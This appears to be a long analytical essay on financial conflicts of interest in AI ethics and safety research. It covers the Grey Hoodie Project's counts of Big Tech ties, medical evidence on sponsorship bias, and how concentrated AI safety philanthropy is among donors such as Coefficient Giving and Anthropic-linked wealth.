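The true figures probably fall between the two extremes, but there is no good way to tell where. Professors with detailed CVs may be more successful at winning all kinds of grants, which would make 58% too high for the whole group. But Abdalla and Abdalla treated every published CV as complete, so a professor who left out a company award counted as a "no", and the top of the range could be too low.

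The paper's table of financial ties among AI professors contains a mistake, at least in the version its authors put online. It gives totals of 75 professors with ties, 10 without and 50 unknown, but the rows for the four universities add up to only 61, 6 and 36. The Stanford and Berkeley rows are identical to those in the table for ethics professors, so somebody probably pasted them in by accident. They cover 30 people, whereas the study's other table of AI professors has 62 at the same two universities. The 32 missing people account for the difference between the rows and the total, so the total seems to be right, as does the 88% figure based on it.

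### Ethics professors and their colleagues

In the table, direct funding was as common among AI professors in general as among those who had written about ethics, at 58% for both, which counts against the idea that companies have singled out ethicists. Many of the professors in the two groups are presumably the same people. The noticeable difference is between AI and the rest of computer science, where subtracting the AI professors from the computer science total leaves 29 funded professors out of 66, or 44%.

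The gap is larger for ties of any kind, at 97% of ethics professors against 88% of AI professors, but it rests on very few people. If ethics professors had ties at the same rate as AI professors, about four of the 33 would have had none, rather than one. That difference of three people, with another 16 unaccounted for, is too small to support a theory.

Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI professors because they recognized that companies' general interest in AI could explain the result, and their charts show the comparison clearly. Even if that interest does explain it, the money could still do harm, because a company that funds most of a department for purely technical reasons might make the department's members reluctant to criticize the company. This reluctance would be a side effect of paying for AI research, so rules aimed only at corporate ethics grants would miss most of it.

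They also looked for opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that 10 out of 17 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, appear to report the same result as 59% of papers on ethical and social implications in "top AI journals". That wording suggests a survey of a whole literature, but the result covers only 17 commentaries in two general science journals.

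### The tobacco comparison

The study's title refers to Project Whitecoat, with the computer scientist's grey hoodie in place of the white coat. Project Whitecoat was a secret effort by the cigarette maker Philip Morris to recruit European scientists who had no previous links to the industry and could testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

Tobacco companies began funding academics on a large scale in the 1950s, as evidence accumulated that smoking caused lung cancer. They set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, with distinguished scientists as advisers. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research that had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this work was good science. But internal documents that emerged in lawsuits showed that lawyers often decided what to fund, and that they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was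 dangerous or nicotine addictive. They were more willing to fund research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets.

Abdalla and Abdalla conclude from this history that the tobacco industry wanted to look socially responsible, influence what universities did, influence the questions that individual scientists asked, and find sympathetic academics it could use. They then look for signs that funding from technology companies serves the same purposes.

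"The Grey Hoodie Project" compares Big Tech's influence on academia with Big Tobacco's, and some of its parallels are stronger than others. As an example of a company influencing a university, it describes how Imperial Tobacco stopped supporting a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped to get a pharmacy chain charged with selling tobacco to a minor. It also reports that Google, Microsoft or Facebook sponsored FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, in each of its first three years. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at the NeurIPS machine learning conference had an organizer with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation. The exception was a workshop on finance, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Imperial Tobacco punished a university for something its students did, but the conference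 figures show only that technology companies are present, not that they punish anyone.

One of their examples of the search for sympathetic academics is that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. This is worrying, but it is philanthropic rather than corporate funding, though the two can be hard to tell apart when a donor made his fortune at a technology company, as Schmidt did at Google.

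Starting with four aims and looking for matches has a more general weakness, because almost any large funder will have some of those aims. AI safety donors and the Pentagon both sponsor workshops, favor certain questions, look for academics who share their concerns, and would like the public to think well of them. If the list fits every funder, it can't help much in deciding which one is the most dangerous. The tobacco industry was exceptional because it knew its product killed people and used research to hide this, which historians know from the documents.

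Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that no comparable set of documents exists for Big Tech. They say they cannot prove, and do not claim, that technology companies intend to influence academia. They believe that industry money distorts research whatever the intention. They call the tobacco analogy "polarizing and imperfect", partly because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and because a death from smoking is much easier to identify than damage to a democracy. They kept it because early readers who knew little about conflicts of interest had been defensive, but thought more critically after being reminded of tobacco.

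Provoking a gut reaction is a risky way to make readers more careful, but the tobacco history is useful because it shows the limits of peer review, which many computer scientists had missed. Some early readers thought peer review would protect the field. It had done little to protect medicine, because a study of lung cancer in bird owners can be perfectly sound. Reviewers judge the papers they receive and have no way to reject a paper for being one of too many on the same convenient topic.

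### Why a financial tie is not a changed conclusion

Even if the 58% figure is exactly right, it would be the same whether companies changed the views of the professors they funded, chose professors who already agreed with them, or simply chose the most prominent people in AI, whatever their opinions. Professors at MIT and Stanford win more grants of every kind than most academics do.

Separating them requires comparing professors with and without company money. The 97% figure doesn't allow that comparison, because only one ethics professor was known to have no tie. The direct funding figure is more promising, since someone could have compared the papers of the 19 funded professors with those of the 14 unfunded ones. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that much of the work on fairness reflects an industry view that technical solutions can fix social problems. This may well be true of the field,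 but they didn't check whether the professors with company money were the ones who wrote that way.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* proposes that repeated pleasant contact with a company makes people more likely to absorb its outlook without noticing. It does not claim that a professor's graduate funding will consciously bias the professor's views ten years later. The theory is plausible but hard to test with a list of grants.

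Mohamed Abdalla interned at Google, and some of his funding came from Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry. He therefore has a tie to Big Tech on the paper's broad measure, yet he wrote one of the harshest criticisms of Big Tech's money. His case is a good reason not to dismiss a researcher because of such a tie, though one counterexample doesn't refute a theory about averages. Companies also use funding ties to cast doubt on research when it suits them. Google questioned a critical report on its academic funding by pointing out that Oracle, a rival, had funded the group behind it. In both cases, the tie is a reason for readers to check the work more carefully before judging it.

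### Later counts of industry ties in AI

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) examined a much larger sample of 78,187 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The share with at least one author from a large technology company rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022.

They also picked one author at random from each paper at the field's main conference in 2022 and searched for CVs, which gave them a sample of 681 people. Among faculty members with enough information online, 66% had received industry funding. The figure was 72% in the United States and 69% in China but 38% in Europe, so national habits or the availability of other money seem to matter a lot. Of the students with available information, 74% had won a company scholarship or done an internship.

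The same study includes a rare check on the reliability of such CV searches. An additional person recoded 20 of the authors and agreed with the original coding in 85% of cases on whether someone had a company grant. Most disagreements in the exercise arose because one coder found information the other had missed. That error rate is tolerable in a sample of several hundred, but a similar rate among the Grey Hoodie study's 33 ethics professors could easily move the 58% figure by several points.

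Gnewuch and Ruas measured funding by paper rather than by researcher. They used the acknowledgments in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, which did not include NeurIPS because it was missing from their database. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of the papers, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51%. The share funded by companies rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

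These results are compatible with the much higher figures for professors, because a professor who takes one Google award in a twenty-year career counts as funded by industry even if public grants paid for nearly all of her papers. Company money looks pervasive when measured over whole careers and modest when measured by acknowledgments, which also omit unacknowledged unrestricted gifts and papers written by companies' own staff.

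Company-funded papers had disproportionate influence. Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of them as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies promote the work they pay for, or because they fund good researchers and give them better equipment. Citation rates have little bearing on whether the papers' conclusions are right.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author grew from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Companies' share of the largest models matters more for independence, because academics who turn down grants still need access to the companies' models.

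The evidence on AI ethics conferences is more qualitative. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) drew on the experience of medicine and public health to argue that industry's involvement leaves gaps in what the community studies. Some conference participants agree. One quoted in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) wanted more care over how researchers from large companies get key positions, and another thought companies could adopt parts of the work in ways that gave them "a false sense of legitimacy". A further comment was that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research". People in the field are well placed to notice neglected questions, but their remarks don't show how common the problem is.

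### Social media research

The most detailed study of company ties concerns social media research. In the preprint *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted funding, jobs and collaborations with company employees that fell within the period covered by each journal's own competing-interest rules, which was three to five years.

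UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) reports that 49% of the papers studied had an author with an industry tie, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere. The "nearly one-third" in the title is the gap between those figures. Even among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

A paper counted as having a tie if any one of its authors had one, and the most common tie was collaboration, so these results don't show that companies pay for half of this research. Only 21% of individual authors had a tie. If those researchers were spread at random, about half of all three-person teams would include at least one. But the ties were very concentrated. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and almost everyone with six or more papers in these journals had a tie.

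That concentration extends to the people who judge other researchers' work. About a third of the academic editors had ties to one of the companies, as did 30% of the 82 peer reviewers who agreed to be named. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that around 80% of the papers had a tied author, editor or reviewer. This estimate is less certain than the others because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who gave their names. But their search of public records also missed a lot, finding only 14% of the years of company funding listed on academic editors' CVs.

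The study also has some evidence of agenda bias. It sorted the papers into five topics by the literature they cited, and three of these had about the expected share of company ties. Papers on how people share misinformation had more ties than expected. Papers on platform dynamics, the topic most likely to reveal harms caused by the platforms, had fewer than expected. A social media company would presumably prefer that the public worry about users who share false headlines than about how it designs its feed. There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics, although the misinformation papers received half as many citations each.

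One would expect this pattern if companies steered research away from their products, but it doesn't prove that they did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the ties changed researchers' priorities or companies chose researchers who already had convenient ones. The result would matter in either case, because in Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection, a field can drift even if companies only choose researchers. The two topics may also attract people from different disciplines, some of which work with companies more readily.

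Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues came closest to evidence on findings in an earlier paper, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), which compared the statistical standards that Meta's researchers used for good and bad news. One internal study of the benefits to users' well-being accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, rather than the usual 0.05. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least that large if there were no real effect. Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 election was stricter, correcting its results for the number of outcomes it tested. One experiment found that people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and the equivalent figure was 0.076 after it, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant, although it would have met the well-being study's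 standard.

The correction was good practice, since a study that tests dozens of outcomes will find some effects by chance. The two studies also had different authors, and nobody has shown that Meta picked the standards to suit itself. Still, the example shows how a funder could get more favorable research without falsifying anything, by accepting weaker evidence for benefits than for harms. Finding out whether this happens regularly would require comparing many studies. None of the work on AI or social media described here does that, and no well-known study of AI compares conclusions by funder.

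### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have compared industry-sponsored studies with other studies for decades. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, covers 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs or medical devices. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a drug worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The data on harmful side effects were too imprecise to show a difference.

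The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks of methodological quality, and were somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something those checks don't capture. Even when a trial is carefully run, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, choose the outcome on which it expects to do well, or leave disappointing results unpublished.

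Part of the difference could also arise because sponsored trials test better drugs, since companies have good reason to pay for a large trial only when earlier results are promising. That explanation doesn't work for reviews of existing evidence, where everyone has the same studies available. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Among reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. The industry may have found people who already believed this, but its reviewers would still have misled readers who relied on them.

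How far the findings on sponsorship bias in medicine apply to AI depends on the kind of research. Comparing industry-funded with independent studies works in medicine because many studies address the same question and the sponsor clearly prefers one answer. Safety evaluations are often similar. If several groups test whether a company's model will help someone make a weapon, the company would like the answer to be no, and an evaluator can choose weak attacks just as a drug company can choose a weak comparison drug. It would be surprising if evaluations that companies commission or run were immune to a bias so well established in medicine.

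The medical evidence is a poor guide to most academic AI ethics. A professor who writes about what fairness means isn't testing a sponsor's product, and it may be unclear which conclusion Google would prefer. A typical medical sponsor also has much more control than the donor of a research gift, since it often designs the trial and owns the data. It would be a mistake to apply the 27% to every professor with a Google award.

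A direct test in AI is feasible, but it would need more data than the Grey Hoodie study had. If the difference were as large as in medicine, with favorable conclusions in 50% of independent evaluations and 64% of sponsored ones, a standard calculation suggests that a study would need roughly 200 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Grey Hoodie study, with 19 funded professors and 14 unfunded ones, would probably have missed an effect of that size. The evaluations in a new study would also have to test similar models for similar dangers, and the coders who classified the conclusions shouldn't know who had paid.

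### Little comparable evidence on defense or philanthropic money

The Grey Hoodie study has no well-known equivalent for defense agencies or the big AI safety donors, let alone one that compares conclusions. Widder and colleagues studied the Pentagon's requests for research, not the resulting papers. They note that defense spending on AI nearly tripled from 2022 to 2023, so there is plenty of defense funding to examine. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described the AI safety community but didn't count how many of its members depend on each donor or test whether the money altered their findings.

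Even the large databases tend not to distinguish defense and philanthropic funders from other non-industry funders. Gnewuch and Ruas counted a funder as industry if it was neither public nor nonprofit, so grants from DARPA, the National Science Foundation and a billionaire's foundation all belong to the other 51%. They have published their list of funders, which someone could use to separate the Pentagon from the civilian agencies.

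Company money has probably received more attention than defense or philanthropic money for reasons that have little to do with how harmful it is. Researchers could follow earlier studies of tobacco and drug company funding. Technology companies have obvious commercial interests, and some have fought publicly with their own ethicists. Professors are also proud of these companies' awards and list them on their CVs, where researchers can see them.

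The harm a funder does depends on how many researchers it funds and how much it changes each one's work. The Grey Hoodie study measures only the first. If companies funded 58% of a field and altered the conclusion of one funded paper in a hundred, that would be about 0.6% of all papers in the field, assuming everyone published at the same rate. A hypothetical funder that reached only 10% of the field but altered one funded paper in five would alter 2%. Both rates of alteration are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

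The strongest influence can be the hardest to measure. If one donor supported nearly everyone who worked on a question, there would be few unfunded researchers to compare them with, just as only one ethics professor in the Grey Hoodie study had no known tie. Studies of published papers also can't include military findings that stayed classified. A longer list of studies about Google therefore shouldn't count against Google in the comparison, though neither problem is evidence that donors or the Pentagon do more damage than companies.

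Counting the safety researchers who have philanthropic funding would be fairly easy. A researcher could match Coefficient Giving's public grant lists to the names on safety papers in a few weeks. Finding similar researchers who work on the same questions with other funding would be harder.

### From ethics professors to safety researchers

The Grey Hoodie figures probably apply reasonably well to professors who do safety research in large computer science departments. Company funding was equally common among AI professors with and without an interest in ethics, and there is no obvious reason for safety to be very different. However, the data are from 2020 and four rich universities. Public agencies may be more important funders elsewhere, as the European figures for language researchers suggest.

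Many safety researchers work at small nonprofits or AI companies and have more to lose than a tenured professor. Money could therefore affect them more on average, even if the same share of them had taken it. Counting financial ties among company employees would be pointless because all of them have one.

Safety researchers may also have less conflict with the companies than ethicists do, since some of them work on problems the companies want solved. A company then has less need to pressure them, but they may more easily adopt its view of which problems are worth solving, which is the kind of influence that worried Abdalla and Abdalla.

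A search of CVs would miss some of the most important dependence in safety research. METR's staff, for example, could truthfully say they have no grants from AI companies, even though much of their work depends on those companies' cooperation. A useful count of safety researchers' dependence would have to include access as well as money, and cover what each person would lose if a particular company stopped cooperating.

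## Concentrated funding, withdrawal and donors' stakes in AI companies

In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank, parted with Barry Lynn and his team of about ten, who studied monopolies. Lynn had publicly praised a $2.7 billion European antitrust fine against Google. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. Google said nobody had threatened to cut the funding, and the think tank's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, blamed Lynn's lack of openness and collegiality. But in an earlier email obtained by the New York Times, she had urged him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others".

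Nobody has shown that Google asked for Lynn's departure, and it may not have needed to. People who run donor-funded organizations may discourage criticism that could jeopardize the renewal of their funding, even when the funder has said nothing.

### What a researcher stands to lose

Suppose a safety group spends $2 million a year and one donor pays $1.2 million of that. The director thinks she could replace a third of the donor's money within a year, so losing the donor would leave a gap of $800,000. If she thinks a critical paper would raise the chance of that loss by five percentage points, the paper has an expected cost of $40,000. If the donor instead paid $400,000 and she could replace half of it, the same paper would have an expected cost of $10,000.

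The real difference is larger, because a group might survive a $200,000 gap by not hiring anyone, while an $800,000 gap could force it to shut down. The director may be wrong about the donor, who might love a critical paper, but she has no easy way to find out.

Vague standards make this guessing harder. The organization that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI, according to Manifund. Most applicants will know whether they have called for violence, but it is much harder to know whether a blunt essay about an AI company will count as coarsening the discussion, so a cautious applicant might tone it down.

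Replacing a donor can be difficult even for a group that has offended nobody. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organization, who described the market as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million, so he had reason to feel aggrieved, and a donor may reject a proposal because it isn't good enough. Still, he fairly describes what an applicant faces when one donor is much larger than the rest.

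The same article reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The fall doesn't show that donors abandoned Redwood, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in full when a donor promises it. Manifund notes that Coefficient has since awarded Redwood more than $70 million over two years. That averages at least $35 million a year, about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. If Redwood's spending grows to match, very few other donors could sustain it at that size.

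### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. It can describe one organization's income or the funding of a whole field. If four donors provide 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of a group's income, the index is

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42

The index is 0.20 for five equal donors (5 × 0.2²) and 1 for a single donor. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. The group with four donors is therefore about as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal donors, because its two small donors add little to the index.

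The index depends on who counts as a separate donor. If three of the five equal donors hold most of their wealth in the same AI company, a fall in its share price would hurt all three at once, and all three would have a reason to dislike a finding that caused it. Treating them as one donor gives shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, which raises the index from 0.20 to 0.44. Counted this way, the group with five donors is slightly more concentrated than the group with four.

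American antitrust agencies use the same index to assess mergers, and their 2023 guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. A nonprofit with five equal donors would score 0.20, so that threshold would be an unreasonable target for nonprofits. The index also doesn't measure how easily a group could replace a donor, which depends on who else funds the subject.

### How concentrated the donors are

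One can calculate the index for AI safety philanthropy from Manifund's figures. Longview Philanthropy, the third-largest funder in Manifund's 2026 estimates, mostly advises rich donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Asia and Europe.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected 2026, $ million | Share |
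|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| All others | 32 | 6% | 138 | 7% |

The index is 0.54 for 2025, equivalent to fewer than two equal donors. Using Coefficient's own 2025 figure of $351 million would lower it only to 0.50. For 2026, the index falls to 0.33, or about three equal donors, if everyone gives what Manifund expects. Coefficient's $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general, and if only $700 million of it went to AI safety, the index would be 0.26. These figures exclude company payrolls and government money.

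Much of the improvement comes from the OpenAI Foundation. Without it, the 2026 index would be 0.42. Adding a donor whose wealth depends on an AI company makes funding look less concentrated, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to criticize that company.

Some of the apparent alternative funders also share a source of money. BlueDot Impact trains people for AI safety work and makes small grants to people entering the field. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and transferred its own program for career changers to it in September 2026. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund until 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz joined him. Of the $63.13 million that the fund recommended in its main 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The fund now depends less on Tallinn, but it is a weaker alternative for a group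 that has lost Moskovitz's support elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving is trying to attract other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), to over $200 million. An earlier edition of Manifund's digest put Coefficient's total giving in 2025 at around $1 billion, so Good Ventures probably still supplied about four-fifths. These totals cover all of Coefficient's causes, and the split for AI safety may differ.

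### FTX's collapse and Good Ventures' exit

The field's most sudden loss of philanthropic money came when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, for reasons unrelated to anyone's research. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the FTX Future Fund that February. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year to projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety, and had committed about $160 million by September. When FTX collapsed, the fund's team resigned and warned that the fund would probably not honor many of the grants it had promised.

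Grantees that had already received FTX money had to decide whether to keep it. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, said it would return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organizations, agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022.

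Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply to it for support. The offer was generous, but it left more people dependent on the largest remaining donor. Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments in the area while it reconsidered how selective to be, so even groups that had never taken FTX's money faced more competition for grants.

Grantees could not have prevented the loss of Bankman-Fried's funding by staying on good terms with him. Good Ventures, by contrast, chose to withdraw from several areas in 2024. These included the welfare of invertebrates and wild animals, the possible moral status of AI systems, and parts of the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in clear thinking whose online forums hosted much early discussion of AI safety. Moskovitz wrote that he wanted to fund fewer areas partly because each one gave critics more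 to attack. He declined to explain individual decisions for the same reason.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, was among those affected. In late 2024 it publicly appealed for about $3 million to cover the next year, telling readers it could no longer rely on Good Ventures. Lightcone survived with help from many smaller donors, but it had the unusual advantage of a website that thousands of potential supporters visit. A team that writes technical papers for a few specialists would struggle to raise money this way.

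Moskovitz is entitled to choose what he funds, and the affected groups could still publish. But a grantee who knows that controversy makes a donor uncomfortable, and doesn't know which decisions it influenced, has good reason to avoid controversial subjects. The withdrawal wasn't permanent in every respect, as Manifund lists Moskovitz among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a new Lightcone platform that advises donors on grants.

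### Early investors in Anthropic

Several of the field's main donors invested in Anthropic when it was new. According to the company's announcement, Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). Schmidt also funds Schmidt Sciences, another donor in Manifund's digest. FTX invested about $500 million the following year, and its bankruptcy estate later sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

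If Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences count as one donor because of these investments, the index rises from 0.54 to 0.74 for 2025 and from 0.33 to 0.44 for 2026. This is the worst case, because someone who invested in 2021 may have sold the shares since then or may not need them to pay for grants. Moskovitz and Schmidt also made most of their money at older technology companies.

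Moskovitz has reportedly moved his Anthropic shares, then worth about $500 million, to a nonprofit. This removes his personal profit, but a nonprofit that holds the shares will still have more to give if the price rises. Coefficient's policy on newer investments is stricter. In October 2026 it said that by default it and Good Ventures donate their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. Manifund reports that Coefficient wants to keep its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in the companies the policy affects. Donating the shares is a good safeguard because the foundation doesn't choose which AI researchers get money.

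Tallinn both invests in AI and pays people to criticize it. In 2023 he said it was good to have a safety-focused company like Anthropic, but that funding one also contributed to proliferation. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on their safety practices. Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. But SaferAI publishes its method and has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic may come first simply because the other companies' practices are worse. The article recommends disclosure, which seems right, but it doesn't show that Tallinn's money helped Anthropic's rating.

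Holden Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy in 2017 when it gave OpenAI $30 million, and he joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy's page about the grant disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Daniela and Dario later helped found Anthropic. Karnofsky, who married Daniela, joined Anthropic in January 2025 after leaving Open Philanthropy.

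*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants. Its claim that nothing could prevent such influence goes too far, because he no longer worked at Coefficient. Some of its figures are also inconsistent. It gives $336 million as both Coefficient's AI safety grants and its giving to all causes since 2011. But a researcher with a critical paper about Anthropic may reasonably wonder how Karnofsky's former colleagues at Coefficient will react to it.

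The OpenAI Foundation is more closely tied to a company than any of these donors. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI and appoints the company's board. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. According to Manifund, by November it had not published a list of those grants or provided a way to apply for AI safety funding. Until it publishes a list, outsiders can't check whether it funds OpenAI's critics.

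### The Anthropic fortune

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, described three separate sources of charitable money, all of which depend on the share price:

- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into its own Public Benefit Fund. It hasn't announced when the fund will distribute the money.
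- About half of its employees have pledged shares, which the company matches at up to three for one. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion, using a price of $95 a share.
- The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled on recipients.

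The fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $144 billion on November 23, down $12 billion in four days. If 1% of the total went to AI safety in one year, that would be $1.4 billion, a little less than Manifund expects all the field's donors to give in 2026.

Most of the charitable money from Anthropic's IPO will probably go to causes other than AI safety, and it probably won't arrive soon. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, notes that charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share, and that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. The co-founders may have to wait up to a year. Donors who put shares into a donor-advised fund, a kind of charitable account, face no deadline for distributing the money to charities.

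The money could still reach a safety researcher without an obvious link to Anthropic. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for new AI wealth. A group could therefore refuse Anthropic's money but still receive money from Anthropic shares through a Coefficient grant. The Next Web argues that the dependency remains whether the money comes from founders, employees or company budgets, because the same few companies are the source.

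This argument seems a little too strong. An employee who has sold her shares and left Anthropic has no more financial interest in its success than anyone else. Thousands of employees will also disagree with one another, and some may want to fund the company's critics. The conflict is most serious while donors still hold large stakes. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce the $144 billion by about $14 billion, which is nearly eight times the expected 2026 budget for AI safety. An ordinary research paper won't cause such a fall, but an independent report on a serious accident might.

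New donors will also create fewer alternatives if they all give through the same organizations. In *The Flood*, Leicht raises this problem with the groups that lobby for AI safety policy in Washington. He thinks there are only a handful, with similar tactics, and that newly rich AI employees will either overfund them or hold back. He admits some bias, because these groups opposed a draft law he liked. Technical research is more varied, but it also has few established grantmakers and a lot of money on the way.

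### METR's refusal

METR takes no money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. This rules out most of the money that Anthropic employees will soon be able to donate.

METR used to be less strict. In an earlier forum post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She added that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some extent, because AI companies offered such high salaries. METR has since tightened its rule despite this constraint, which is better evidence of commitment than a refusal by a group that nobody at Anthropic wanted to fund.

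METR can be selective about donors because it has many other supporters. It names the Audacious Project (a funding program housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British AI Security Institute, among others. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Coefficient isn't on the list. The list doesn't give each donor's share, so outsiders can't calculate METR's concentration index, but its funding is probably much less concentrated than that of the field as a whole.

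The rule doesn't cover investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations, so it accepts money connected to two early investors in Anthropic. This is a weaker tie than a donation from Anthropic's chief executive, and METR promises that when it assesses a company, it will disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Excluding every donor with AI shares would be hard now that anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. METR still depends on AI companies for access to their models.

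Few safety groups could copy METR immediately. The Astralis Foundation, which supports METR, has a comparable rule for its own donors, so a modest amount of such money is available. Groups can also limit any one donor's share. GiveWell (2017), which recommends effective charities, caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. A safety group with the same cap would have to raise four dollars elsewhere for every dollar from Coefficient. GiveWell can do this because it has a large following among ordinary donors.

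### Harvard and Joan Donovan

A university's donors can have interests that conflict with those of researchers who never applied to them for funding. In December 2023 Joan Donovan, who had led research on misinformation at the Harvard Kennedy School, accused Harvard of forcing her out to please Meta. She had been working on a project to publish internal Facebook documents leaked by Frances Haugen. Jamali (2024), in *Is Big Tech using philanthropy to influence universities?*, notes that her departure followed a $500 million donation to Harvard from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the charity that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, runs with his wife. The gift paid for an institute that studies natural and artificial intelligence.

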